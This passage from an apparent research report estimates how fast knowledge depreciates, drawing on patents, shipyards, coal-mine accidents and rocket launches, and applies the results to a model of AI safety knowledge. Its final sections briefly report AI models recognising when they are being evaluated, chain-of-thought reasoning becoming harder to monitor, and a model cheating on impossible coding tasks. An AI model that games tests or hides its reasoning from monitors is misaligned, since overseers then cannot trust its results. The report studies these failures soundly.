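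The low citation-based rates fit the expectation that social value lasts longer than private value, as Pakes and Schankerman also thought likely. But de Rassenfosse and Jaffe's survey gives even lower rates for private value. They explain that private value could outlast social value if a better invention makes an older one technically obsolete while the older one continues to sell, or if the same owner profits from both.

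### Obsolescence that depends on new ideas

Caballero and Jaffe also tested whether an idea's age or the number of newer ideas better explains its obsolescence. They first assumed that old ideas lose a fixed percentage of their usefulness every year, then made the loss depend on how many patents had appeared since. The second version reduced the squared errors by about 30 percent. The pace of invention varied a lot during the century, and old patents lost citations faster when many new ones appeared.

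This explains why the yearly rate of obsolescence could rise even though ω was constant. Inventors took out more patents per year, and Caballero and Jaffe estimate that a patent in 1990 contained about three times as many new ideas as one in 1900. They could not count ideas directly, so they inferred the number largely from how fast each year's patents displaced older ones. Mead points out that the study does not estimate rates for separate industries, so the increase might only reflect a shift in inventive activity towards industries where knowledge had always become obsolete quickly.

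Their equation for obsolescence has the same form as Gan's transfer loss, with the number of new ideas in place of the gain in AI capability. The patent evidence therefore gives some support to his choice to make the loss depend on progress instead of time. It does not help set the size of the loss, because nobody knows how many patents' worth of new ideas correspond to a given gain in AI capability.

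Caballero and Jaffe construct a knowledge stock by adding up all past ideas, each weighted by its current usefulness. Unlike ordinary research capital, this stock can settle at a lower level when the economy produces more ideas. If an economy produces 100 ideas a year and each removes 0.1 percent of the usefulness of every older idea, obsolescence is 10 percent a year, and with a γ of 0.7 the stock settles at 875. At 200 ideas a year, obsolescence doubles to 20 percent and the stock settles at 778. With ordinary depreciation at a fixed yearly rate, doubling the number of ideas would double the stock.

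The faster economy ends up with the smaller stock because new ideas make older ones obsolete immediately but take time to spread. If knowledge spread instantly, both economies would have a stock of 1,000. But a risk modeler could not just substitute this stock for Gan's S. Caballero and Jaffe's stock measures how much past ideas help to produce the next one, and technology still advances more quickly in the faster economy despite its smaller stock. If protection depended on the stock, doubling safety research would make AI systems more dangerous, which is absurd unless the new findings undermined the old ones.

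Caballero and Jaffe separately estimated what they call creative destruction, the loss of market value that new products impose on older ones. They used the patents and market values of 567 large US firms from 1965 to 1981. A firm that invented nothing lost on average about 4 percent of its value a year relative to its industry. This rate fell from about 7 percent in the mid-1960s to 2 percent in the late 1970s, while the citation-based rate stayed roughly level during the 1970s. The rates at which market value and usefulness to inventors decline can therefore change differently over time, even within the same study.

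Drugs had the highest rate of creative destruction, at about 25 percent a year, although most other methods put drugs among the industries whose research lasts longest. Caballero and Jaffe think some of the variation between industries arises because patents measure invention better in some than in others. Where patents are a poorer measure, firms rely more on secrecy, experience and marketing to protect their profits.

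### Energy knowledge

Energy savings are easier to compare with safety than a firm's profit is, because a more efficient furnace saves fuel for anyone who uses it, and copying it spreads the savings. *The Effect of New Technology on Energy Consumption* (Popp, 1998) used patents to build a stock of energy knowledge for each of 13 energy-intensive industries and estimated its effect on the industry's energy use. The median new patent produced long-run savings with a present value of nearly $9 million.

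He then simulated a 10 percent tax on energy. In the short run, most of the savings came from firms replacing energy with other inputs. In the long run, new technology saved much more, because research accumulates. A conclusion of this kind depends on how fast the stock decays, since savings from research cannot build up for long if the knowledge soon becomes obsolete. (Knowledge stocks have a similar role in models of climate policy.)

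Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used patent citations to measure the quality of existing knowledge. He studied US patents from 1970 to 1994, which cover 11 energy technologies according to *Energy Patent Citations Over Time*, a later study that used an updated version of the data. In an earlier draft, Popp (1999) explains that the citations show how useful the existing knowledge in an energy field was to inventors in each year. He used this measure and energy prices to explain the number of new inventions, and found that high prices and useful existing knowledge both led to considerably more innovation.

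*Energy Patent Citations Over Time* studies citations within separate energy technologies, whereas Caballero and Jaffe study the economy as a whole. This partly addresses Mead's objection, because a shift of research from one industry to another cannot look like faster obsolescence within a single technology. But Popp's 2002 article uses citations to measure whether old knowledge helps people invent. Old furnaces keep saving fuel after inventors lose interest in them, and a safety method may likewise keep preventing accidents after researchers stop building on it.

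### Why fewer citations need not mean less use

Inventors stop citing some knowledge because everyone has absorbed it. Engineers, for example, use calculus every day without citing Newton. Inventors can also cite a newer patent instead of the older one it builds on. If one inventor improves a battery and a second improves that version, a third may cite only the second patent, even though it contains the first inventor's idea.

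Absorption, in which people stop citing an idea because it has become common practice, makes knowledge appear to decay faster than it does. Suppose the use of an idea falls by 3 percent a year, and each year absorption removes 5 percent of the citations that would have remained. Citations then fall by about 8 percent a year. The share of that decline due to absorption cannot be determined from citation counts alone, and the correction could be largest for the most successful ideas. For example, a safety test that every AI developer runs before a release may no longer be cited because it is routine.

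A related problem arises when a company replaces a test with a better one. Researchers stop citing the old test, so a citation measure counts it as obsolete, even though the new test does everything the old one did. As in Griliches's example of a rival's improved product, a modeler who writes off the old test must add the full value of the new one, not just its improvement over the old one.

Growth in the number of patents distorts citation ages in two opposite ways. One is that reference lists contain more recent patents than old ones because more recent patents exist. If the number of new patents grows by 5 percent a year and every existing patent is equally likely to be cited, an economist who looked only at citation ages would find a decay rate of 5 percent even though there is no decay. The same problem affects the ages of references in AI papers.

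Counting the citations a single patent receives over time errs in the opposite direction, because more patents appear each year and each makes more citations. In Caballero and Jaffe's sample, the average patent made 5.0 citations in 1975 and 7.6 in 1992, an increase of about 2.4 percent a year. With 5 percent annual growth in the number of patents as well, an old patent could lose more than 7 percent of its usefulness every year and still receive the same number of citations each year.

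Caballero and Jaffe correct for both kinds of growth and attribute the rising number of citations per patent to changes in practice, such as computer searches that made it easier to find earlier patents and a stronger legal duty to disclose them. This interpretation has little effect on their estimate of the general pattern of obsolescence but a large effect on their estimate of the potency of ideas. They estimate that the average idea from the start of the twentieth century helped later inventors about five times as much as a recent idea, and that the useful stock of public knowledge fell by about 30 percent between 1960 and 1990. If citations rose because inventors were making more use of earlier work, the decline would be smaller or might disappear.

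A patent can also cite earlier patents without using the knowledge in them. The patent examiner makes the final decision about which citations to include, and the inventor may never have heard of some of the cited patents. Recent patents have not yet had time to collect most of their citations, and Li and Hall warn that this biases citation-based estimates of a patent's value.

De Rassenfosse and Jaffe, who mention earlier citation work by Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1996), doubt that citations show how fast an owner's revenue falls. They think citations more likely measure technological obsolescence. This makes citations better suited to a risk model than profits or renewals, because they don't count copying as a loss. But a citation function has no separate term for forgetting. Citations to a method would fall in the same way whether something better replaced it or the only people who understood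 it left and nobody could use it any more, though the protection would be lost only if the method were forgotten.

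## Studies of organizations that forget, including what they learned from accidents

Researchers can sometimes use production records to tell forgetting from obsolescence, which they cannot do with citations. If a factory makes the same product with the same machines for years and its costs rise after a long stoppage, the staff have probably forgotten something. Researchers have looked for such losses in shipyards and aircraft plants. Others have studied how long a mine or a launch operator stays safer after an accident, a question closer to AI safety.

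### Learning curves and the retention parameter

A learning curve describes how the cost of making something falls as the producer gains experience:

c = a · Q^(−b)

Here c is the cost of one more unit, often measured in hours of labour, and Q is the number of units made so far. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets the speed of learning. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20 percent.

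This formula counts a ship built three years ago as much as one built last month. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace Q with a stock of experience, E:

E(t) = λE(t−1) + q(t)

The yard makes q(t) units in month t, and the retention parameter λ is the share of its experience that it retains from one month to the next. The equation is the perpetual inventory method with output in place of research spending, and λ corresponds to 1 − d. When λ is 1, the yard loses no experience and E equals Q.

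Researchers look for the λ that best fits the costs. This is hard when output is steady, just as it is hard to estimate the depreciation rate when research budgets are steady. If a yard builds 10 ships a month and retains 94 percent of its experience each month, E will level off at about 167 ships and costs will stop falling. But costs may also stop falling because the workers have nothing left to learn. A yard that stops production and later resumes it gives much better evidence.

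Raising a monthly retention rate to the twelfth power gives the yearly rate, so at 94 percent a month, the yard keeps 48 percent of its experience over a year (0.94^12). The table's last column shows how much more the next ship would cost after a year without production, if b is 0.32.

| Loss per month | Experience left after a year | Depreciation rate per year | Half-life | Rise in cost after a year's stoppage |
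|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 percent | 97 percent | 2.4 months | 204 percent |
| 15 percent | 14 percent | 86 percent | 4.3 months | 87 percent |
| 6 percent | 48 percent | 52 percent | 11 months | 27 percent |
| 3 percent | 69 percent | 31 percent | 23 months | 12 percent |

(The 15 percent in this table is a monthly rate, unrelated to the yearly 15 percent convention for research capital.)

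### Liberty ships and aircraft

During the Second World War, US shipyards built large numbers of a standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, and economists have used their records to study learning ever since. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) compared several producers and concluded that knowledge gained in production depreciates rapidly, so cumulative output, the usual measure of learning, greatly overstates how much knowledge lasts. César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, puts the paper's estimate of the depreciation rate at 15 to 25 percent a month in a passage quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*.

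Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives that were detailed enough to account for changes in what the yards were building. He found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero." Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3 to 6 percent a month and says an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 percent, but 3 percent would take nearly two years. Estimates from the same wartime program therefore range from no loss to the loss of almost everything within a year.

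One reason for the disagreement is that other things besides experience were changing in the yards. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) studied Calship, one of the largest yards. As its output per worker rose, machinery per worker increased and quality fell, which he measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. So some of the rise in output per worker that economists had attributed to learning came from investment in equipment, and some came from worse shipbuilding.

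Omitting data on equipment can also make a yard seem forgetful. New equipment raises output and saves labour at the same time, so a yard's recent output is a better guide to its present equipment than its output of two years ago. An economist without this data may then find that only recent production lowers costs, and conclude that the yard has forgotten what it learned from earlier production.

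A change of product has a similar effect. When a yard switches to a different ship, its hours per ship go up because some of its experience does not apply, even if the workers remember all of it. This is closer to transfer loss than to forgetting, but it will show up as forgetting in an equation that contains only time and output. Staff turnover is harder to classify. If experienced welders leave and the yard hires beginners, the yard has lost skill, though the welders who left still have it. Thompson used the archive data to examine how turnover and forgetting are related.

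Aircraft orders rise and fall, so aircraft makers have interruptions in production that shipyards often lacked, and the cost of an additional plane does not always drop as learning theory predicts. Benkard's study of Lockheed (2000) became influential evidence that forgetting is one reason. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a challenge from two economists, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They had seen what happens on an assembly line when production slows, and they asked whether the higher costs come from forgetting or from other disruptions. For example, a plant that halves its output may still need all its supervisors and inspectors, so the hours per plane go up even though everyone remembers how to do the job.

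Some researchers have found no evidence of forgetting. In *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies*, Watkins re-examined production data for land-based weapon systems and could not confirm that knowledge depreciates. Watkins advised military buyers to keep using the ordinary learning curve.

In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania weekly for a year and a half and found that unit costs fell as the stores gained experience. Pizza-making changes little in 18 months, so obsolescence could hardly explain any loss of knowledge. But a pizza store's knowledge consists mostly of habits and routines, whereas much AI safety knowledge is recorded in papers, code and test results. A depreciation rate measured in stores or shipyards would probably overstate how fast people forget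 written findings, though it may be more relevant to the skills needed to apply them.

### How long a fatal accident keeps a mine safer

Costs are still an indirect guide to safety, as the Liberty ships showed. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied accidents directly, using US coal-mining data from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents, according to Brigham Young University, where Madsen worked.

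| Event | Effect on the chance of a fatal accident | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85 percent lower | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth year |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7 percent lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | 2.5 to 3 percent lower | Still present after two years, stronger after three or four, then fading |

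Serious accidents had a much larger and longer-lasting effect than minor ones. Even so, the speed of the decline surprised Madsen, who had expected people to remember for more than four or five years.

In Gan's risk model, an 85 percent lower hazard corresponds to about 1.9 units of safety knowledge, S. If that knowledge depreciated by 15 percent a year from the day of the accident, the hazard would still be 57 percent below normal after five years. At Li and Hall's software rate of 31 percent, it would be 26 percent below normal. The mines were back to normal by then, so the protection faded faster than either rate implies.

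No constant depreciation rate fits the pattern well. To bring the reduction below 5 percent by the fifth year, the rate would have to be over 50 percent a year, and most of the protection would then be gone within two years. But the mines were still much safer at that point. A better description is two years of strong protection followed by a quick decline.

Estimates of how quickly the effect fades are somewhat uncertain because they depend on rather few repeat accidents. Madsen calculated that an average mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years. If the mines in question had average risk, 938 accidents would be followed by just 7 or 8 repeats in the next two years, even if nobody learned anything. Mines that have had a fatal accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the true number is likely to be higher, though still small.

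His data also could not show why the effect fades. He pointed to staff turnover of 37 percent a year, since people who leave take their memory of the accident with them. If everyone were equally likely to leave, 40 percent of the staff from the time of the accident would remain after two years and 10 percent after five. That roughly matches the return to normal by the fifth year, though turnover alone would have weakened the effect sooner.

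Madsen also suggested that a death reminds people to follow safety procedures they already have. If he is right, people at the mine mainly became more attentive, rather than more knowledgeable, and their attention then faded. The procedures may have been as good in the fifth year as in the first.

### Safety knowledge or safety effort

*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that in the second year after a mining disaster, other mines in the same state had accident rates 18 to 80 percent lower, but their productivity was 11 percent lower. There was some evidence that they also employed more managers. At standard values for lives and injuries, the lost production cost about 2.5 times as much as the extra safety was worth.

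A mine that slows down and adds managers can become safer without learning anything, and the extra safety will disappear when the mine returns to its old pace. This protection is a flow rather than a stock of knowledge. Someone who saw only the accident figures would think the mine had learned a lesson and then forgotten it.

The evidence on whether other mines learn is also mixed. *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014) reports fewer minor accidents and lower production within the affected state, but no significant effect on mines nationwide. Madsen found a nationwide effect of only 2.5 to 3 percent, which another method could miss. According to BYU, this effect probably grew after three or four years because of stricter regulation. By then the mine that had the accident was already losing its own extra protection, so regulation may preserve a lesson for longer than the people who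 first learned it do.

### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010) directly estimated how much knowledge orbital launch organizations retain. They modeled each organization's experience as two stocks, one from successful launches and one from failures, that could depreciate at different rates. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that they used more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. After a year, organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

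These figures correspond to depreciation rates of 11 percent a year for knowledge from failures, a half-life of about six years, and 66 percent a year for knowledge from successes, a half-life of about eight months. After three years, 70 percent of the knowledge from a failure would remain, compared with 4 percent from a success. strategy+business attributes the difference to how organizations respond to a failure, by looking for the fault, writing down the reasons and deciding who was responsible.

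Organizations seem to learn much less from near misses than from accidents. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. When the same fault destroyed Columbia in early 2003 and killed its crew of seven, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

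A statistical weakness in the launch estimates could by itself produce much of the apparent learning from failure. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) lists Madsen and Desai among several teams that model each outcome using the numbers of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder tested this method on simulated data in which every attempt had a 1 percent chance of failing, regardless of earlier outcomes. In one set of 1,000 attempts with six failures, each past failure still appeared to lower the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points.

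This happens because of how the counts are built. Between one failure and the next, the number of past successes keeps rising while the number of past failures stays the same. Each failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that run, so the regression estimates that past successes raise the risk of failure. But the failure rate does not rise over the whole record, so the regression offsets this effect by estimating that past failures lower the risk. The usual significance test should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, but with these data it gave one nearly half the time.

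Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants with a method that avoids this bias, comparing each operation's outcome with the outcomes of the next few. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis a failed operation made another failure more likely. They did not redo the launch study, and they note that other controls or a transformation of the data can weaken the bias. Giving old launches less weight is one such transformation, so the 89 and 34 percent figures may be less distorted than estimates from plain totals. It would still be unwise to treat 11 percent a year as a measured rate of forgetting.

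### Drug companies and the return of old priorities

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, offer a reason safety lessons fade even when the organization still has the knowledge. After a serious error, they argue, a firm gives more attention to safety and less to innovation or efficiency. As the effect of the error weakens, the firm returns to its other goals and eventually makes another serious error. They developed this account from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on US drug companies between 1997 and 2004. In Avnet's *Never Again…*, one of the three writes that a third of the 146 companies had a serious drug error in that period. Those companies then applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing.

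Organizations forget the lessons of a failure partly because they succeed in preventing similar ones. In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, Polidoro explains that this success gives a company a false sense of security, while the press and the public lose interest. New products and cost cuts then seem more urgent. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* also lists staff turnover, reorganization and new leaders as causes.

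Tests and patent applications measure a company's priorities, so this evidence does not show how much harm the extra testing prevented or how fast that protection faded. It also does not compare serious errors with minor ones. The claim that organizations remember serious failures longer therefore depends mainly on the evidence from coal mines, with some support from the launch data.

### Forgetting in a model of AI risk

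These studies come closer to what a risk model needs than profits or patents do, because they measure performance or accidents, which do not get worse when a competitor copies a method. They also suggest that Gan's equation for safety knowledge lacks a term. With forgetting at a monthly rate f, it would be

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − d · (dF/dt) · S − f · S

The new term matters most during a pause. Transfer loss stops when capability stops rising, but people still leave and skills still fade. In Gan's baseline, a 12-month pause with the usual safety research adds 1.03 to S and cuts later hazards to 36 percent of their former level. If that new knowledge faded by 3 percent a month, about 0.87 would remain at the end of the pause, and hazards would be 42 percent of their former level. At 15 percent a month, 0.48 would remain, and hazards would be 62 percent. At the higher rate, S could never rise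 above about 0.57 without faster research, however long the pause lasted.

Thompson's work makes a forgetting rate of 15 percent a month hard to defend even for shipyards, and zero is a reasonable low estimate for f. The studies also measure forgetting only within single organizations. When a mine's staff forget a lesson, the regulator and people at other mines may still remember it. Similarly, a company whose safety experts have left can still read published research, but it can't turn to outsiders for lost knowledge about its private models and internal procedures.

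Mines and shipyards also changed slowly compared with AI systems, so a rate of forgetting from these industries accounts for little transfer loss. A modeler who expects both forgetting and transfer loss would have to account for transfer loss separately.

The catastrophe Gan considers is irreversible, so AI developers cannot become safer by having had one. They can learn only from research and smaller incidents, and in the coal mines the benefit of a minor accident lasted a year. A developer might do better by investigating small incidents as thoroughly as NASA investigated Columbia. For the same reason, Madsen recommended that mines learn more from their minor accidents.

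If most of what fades after an accident is attention, a depreciation rate is the wrong way to model that part of the loss. Attention can disappear in a month when a company is rushing to release a product, and a new accident can restore it overnight. Aschenbrenner's model suits such changes better than a stock that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, because its hazard depends on the people currently working on safety as well as on the technology they use.

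## How long AI safety work has stayed useful

Coal mines and launch operators have decades of accident records, which let researchers estimate how fast the lessons of an accident fade. AI developers have no comparable record, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of the depreciation rate of AI safety knowledge.

A few works come close to estimating a decay rate. Failure First's *Evaluation Half-Life*, posted on a website of unreviewed research, defines an evaluation's half-life as the number of months until its ability to rank models by their true level of safety falls by half. Measuring this requires knowing the models' true level of safety, which the evaluation itself is meant to determine. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examines the age of the models tested in 40 studies of generative AI, but it uses "half-lives" as a metaphor and doesn't estimate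 a decay rate.

*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) applies the perpetual inventory method to firms' AI capability, not safety knowledge. It uses the conventional depreciation rate of 15 percent and gets similar results with rates of 20 and 30 percent. As in the older studies of firms' output, these results are not evidence that 15 percent is the right rate.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and it differs a lot between papers, tests, training methods and the people who know how to use them.

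### The age of the work that researchers cite

The work AI researchers cite is much more recent than it used to be. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) collected the references of about 300,000 papers posted to a preprint server between 2013 and 2022. The table gives the average age of a reference, in years, for some of the papers' fields.

| Field | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |
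|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics | 10.3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |

References became younger in all four AI fields but older in data structures and algorithms, by about a tenth, and in particle physics, by about a third. Nguyen and Eger think references in AI became younger because researchers there produce new knowledge at ever shorter intervals, so old knowledge goes out of date sooner. Most of the change came before 2018, however, and the data end in 2022.

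If the number of references falls exponentially with age, an average age of 6.15 years implies a decline of about 15 percent per year of age. This happens to equal the conventional depreciation rate for research capital, but the same calculation gives 9 percent for language processing in 2013.

As with patents, growth in the number of papers makes references younger. Submissions in language processing rose about 32-fold between 2013 and 2022, or 47 percent a year. At that growth rate, the average reference would be less than three years old if researchers cited every existing paper equally often. The actual average is about twice that, probably in part because many researchers only started using the server during this period, which made submissions grow faster than the field.

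Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, studied about 240 million papers in 20 fields and found a smaller decline. In language processing, the age of citations had fallen 12.8 percent from its earlier peak, and in machine learning it had fallen 5.5 percent. The growing number of papers does not seem to explain all of the decline, because citation ages across the 20 fields still fell when Wahle and colleagues controlled for it.

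Another result from Nguyen and Eger is hard to reconcile with their averages. They report that only 14 percent of references in language-processing papers from 2013 were at least ten years old. If the other 86 percent were four years old on average, the oldest 14 percent would have to average about 53 years to produce the overall average of 10.9 years. The downward trend is therefore more reliable than the reported ages.

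None of these figures covers safety papers separately. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) examines a topic closer to safety. Reward models score an AI system's answers so that training can reinforce the better ones. The paper counts citations in reward model papers by field, not by the age of the cited work. Almost 40 percent go to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning, and few go to research on evaluation metrics, which also score the quality of answers.

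This separation can lead researchers to overlook a tool that still works. One benchmark tests whether reward models can identify which of two translations human judges preferred. Its creators found the harder cases difficult for current models and called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any of the metrics that translation researchers already used. Gehrmann tested one such metric from 2022, which is far smaller than the leading language models. On the harder cases, it was right 86 percent of the time for English-to-Chinese translations, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on German-to-English translations, at 59 percent compared with 71.

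Citation ages cannot show how often this happens. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) defines "citational amnesia" as a tendency not to cite enough good and relevant past work, and says that nobody can measure it directly. Measuring it would require experts to judge which uncited papers were good and relevant.

### Tests that lost their use

A safety test can quite suddenly stop being useful for the newest models. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

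A constant depreciation rate describes such a loss poorly. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every four months. It reaches 16 hours after 16 months. The tasks work well until then, but afterwards they can only show that a new model's horizon is above 16 hours. To get another 16 months of use, METR would need tasks that take a person up to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. The old tasks would still work for weaker models.

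A test that is still difficult can also lose value if a model recognizes that it is being tested, because the model's behaviour may then no longer show what it would do in ordinary use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in an experimental training run.

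If the two percentages are shares of test cases, and a case is worthless once the model recognizes it as a test, the share of useful cases fell from 98 to 79.4 percent, a loss of 19 percent within a single training run. The real loss could be smaller, because a model may behave the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. It could also be larger, because researchers may not detect every time the model recognizes one.

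Some methods depend on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. Researchers still knew how to read the reasoning, but doing so revealed less about the new model. This is a clear case of transfer loss, but it can't be turned into a value for a risk model without a measure of how much protection the monitoring had provided.

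Researchers can often repair a test that has become too easy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses public benchmarks and automated auditing tools to study ten ways models fail to behave as intended. It notes that researchers have to adapt the benchmarks to each model, because the tasks are easier for more capable models.

Adapting a test takes much less work than inventing it again. If a team has to replace a third of its test questions for every new model and receives two new models a year, only 44 percent of the original questions remain after a year. But the team still knows nearly everything it did about how to write them. A modeler who used 44 percent as the surviving share of safety knowledge would greatly overstate the loss.

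The parts of a safety test also lose value for different reasons. Failure First distinguishes a test's attacks, which try to provoke harmful answers, from its evaluator, which judges the answers. Attacks stop working because developers learn to block them, while evaluators become unreliable because new models write answers the evaluators weren't designed to judge.

Only the evaluator's decline is clearly bad for safety. When developers make a model resistant to an attack, the attack becomes less useful as a test because the model has become safer. But the attack's success rate would fall in the same way if the developers had only blocked the exact wording of the test, and then the model might be as vulnerable as before and the good result would be misleading.

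### Methods and concepts that lasted

Learning from human preferences has lasted through many generations of AI models. People compare two of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the predictions is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

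where r is the score the reward model gives to an output. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952.

According to Gehrmann, researchers introduced the method in 2017 for games and robotics. A 2018 essay proposed using reward models to align AI systems in general. Researchers applied the method to written summaries in 2020 and to InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, in 2022. Many parts of the method have changed since 2017.

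| Part of the method | In 2017 | In later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Games and robotics | Summaries, then instructions of all kinds |
| Judge | People | People or other AI models |
| Source of the reward | A separate reward model | A reward model, the language model's own probabilities, or an automatic check of the answer |
| Basic idea | Learn from judgments what counts as good behaviour | The same, except where automatic checks replace judgments |

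The method's depreciation rate depends on whether one counts the basic idea or its parts. The basic idea was still widely used in 2025, which would mean no depreciation in eight years. But three of the four parts in the table have changed or now have substitutes. If only a quarter of the method had survived, the rate would be 16 percent a year. Neither count measures how much risk the method removes.

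Training on human feedback makes products more helpful, so companies also have a commercial reason to keep using it. Its survival therefore does not prove that it protects against catastrophe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this training is not enough for tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, because people may approve of a wrong answer. One such task is deciding whether a collection of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. As AI systems take on more of these tasks, training on human feedback may cover less of the danger even while everyone still uses it.

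Some concepts have also lasted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, described five problems, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). One was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Another was scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

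Researchers still use both terms. Gehrmann treats reward hacking as a central difficulty for reward models, and Bowkis and colleagues consider scalable oversight one of the two leading approaches to training AI systems for safety research. They also cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks. The concept of reward hacking is still useful after ten years partly because nobody has solved the problem. A good description of a danger can guide research for a long time without reducing the danger much by itself.

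Other early work has received less attention since researchers turned to large language models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports how the topics of safety papers changed between 2020 and 2025.

| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding of models | 55.9 percent | 32.5 percent |
| Agent foundations | 17.6 percent | 0.6 percent |
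| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modeling | 18 percent | 60 percent |

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions, has nearly disappeared. It may have become obsolete because the problems it addressed matter less for language models. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that certain earlier concerns do not apply to them. But researchers may also have moved to topics with more funding or quicker results, and the theory could become relevant again if future AI systems work differently. AI systems that do research might also take up an agenda that people left unfinished.

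A topic's share of safety papers can fall even as researchers publish more on it. If the total number of safety papers had grown tenfold between 2020 and 2025, there would be almost six times as many interpretability papers in 2025 as in 2020, despite their smaller share, but only about a third as many on agent foundations. The percentages are also unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers, which probably include the earliest years.

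### Tests on successor models

The most direct way to measure transfer loss would be to apply the same safety method to an AI model and to its successor. Suppose a training method lowers the rate of some dangerous behaviour from 20 to 5 percent in the first model, but only from 20 to 10 percent in the second. In the units of Gan's model, the method contributes ln 4, or 1.39, to the first model's protection and ln 2, or 0.69, to the second's, so half of its protective effect against this behaviour did not transfer.

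Researchers seem to rarely repeat their tests on newer models. Iacono looked at 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and only three clearly repeated at least some of their tests on a newer model. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model had a public successor from the same family.

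Iacono chose the studies for variety rather than at random, and they cover fields such as medicine and education as well as AI. They therefore do not show how common retesting is in safety research.

The more specific evidence on safety is also limited. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* does not test whether its improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. That would be an easier test than moving to a new generation of models, because it would involve the same model.

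Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 27.8 percent, and Navaie was the only person who coded them. Independent verification differs from testing a method on a successor model, but if nobody has confirmed a result on the original model, it is hard to tell whether a method that fails on the next one has stopped working or never worked.

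A result can be out of date for current models and still be true. Iacono points out that an old study remains evidence about the system the researchers tested, even as the range of systems its conclusion applies to shrinks. He expects measured accuracy and refusal rates to change quickly with new releases, while typical patterns of error may persist even when the scores change. He presents this as a proposal and has not tested it.

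If he is right, knowing how often a model resists a particular attack would lose value sooner than knowing why the attack works. A single decay parameter would average the two rates.

The yearly depreciation rate also depends on how often developers release new models. Suppose 90 percent of a method's protection carries over from each model to the next. The method then depreciates by 10 percent a year if one new model comes out each year, and by 27 percent if three do.

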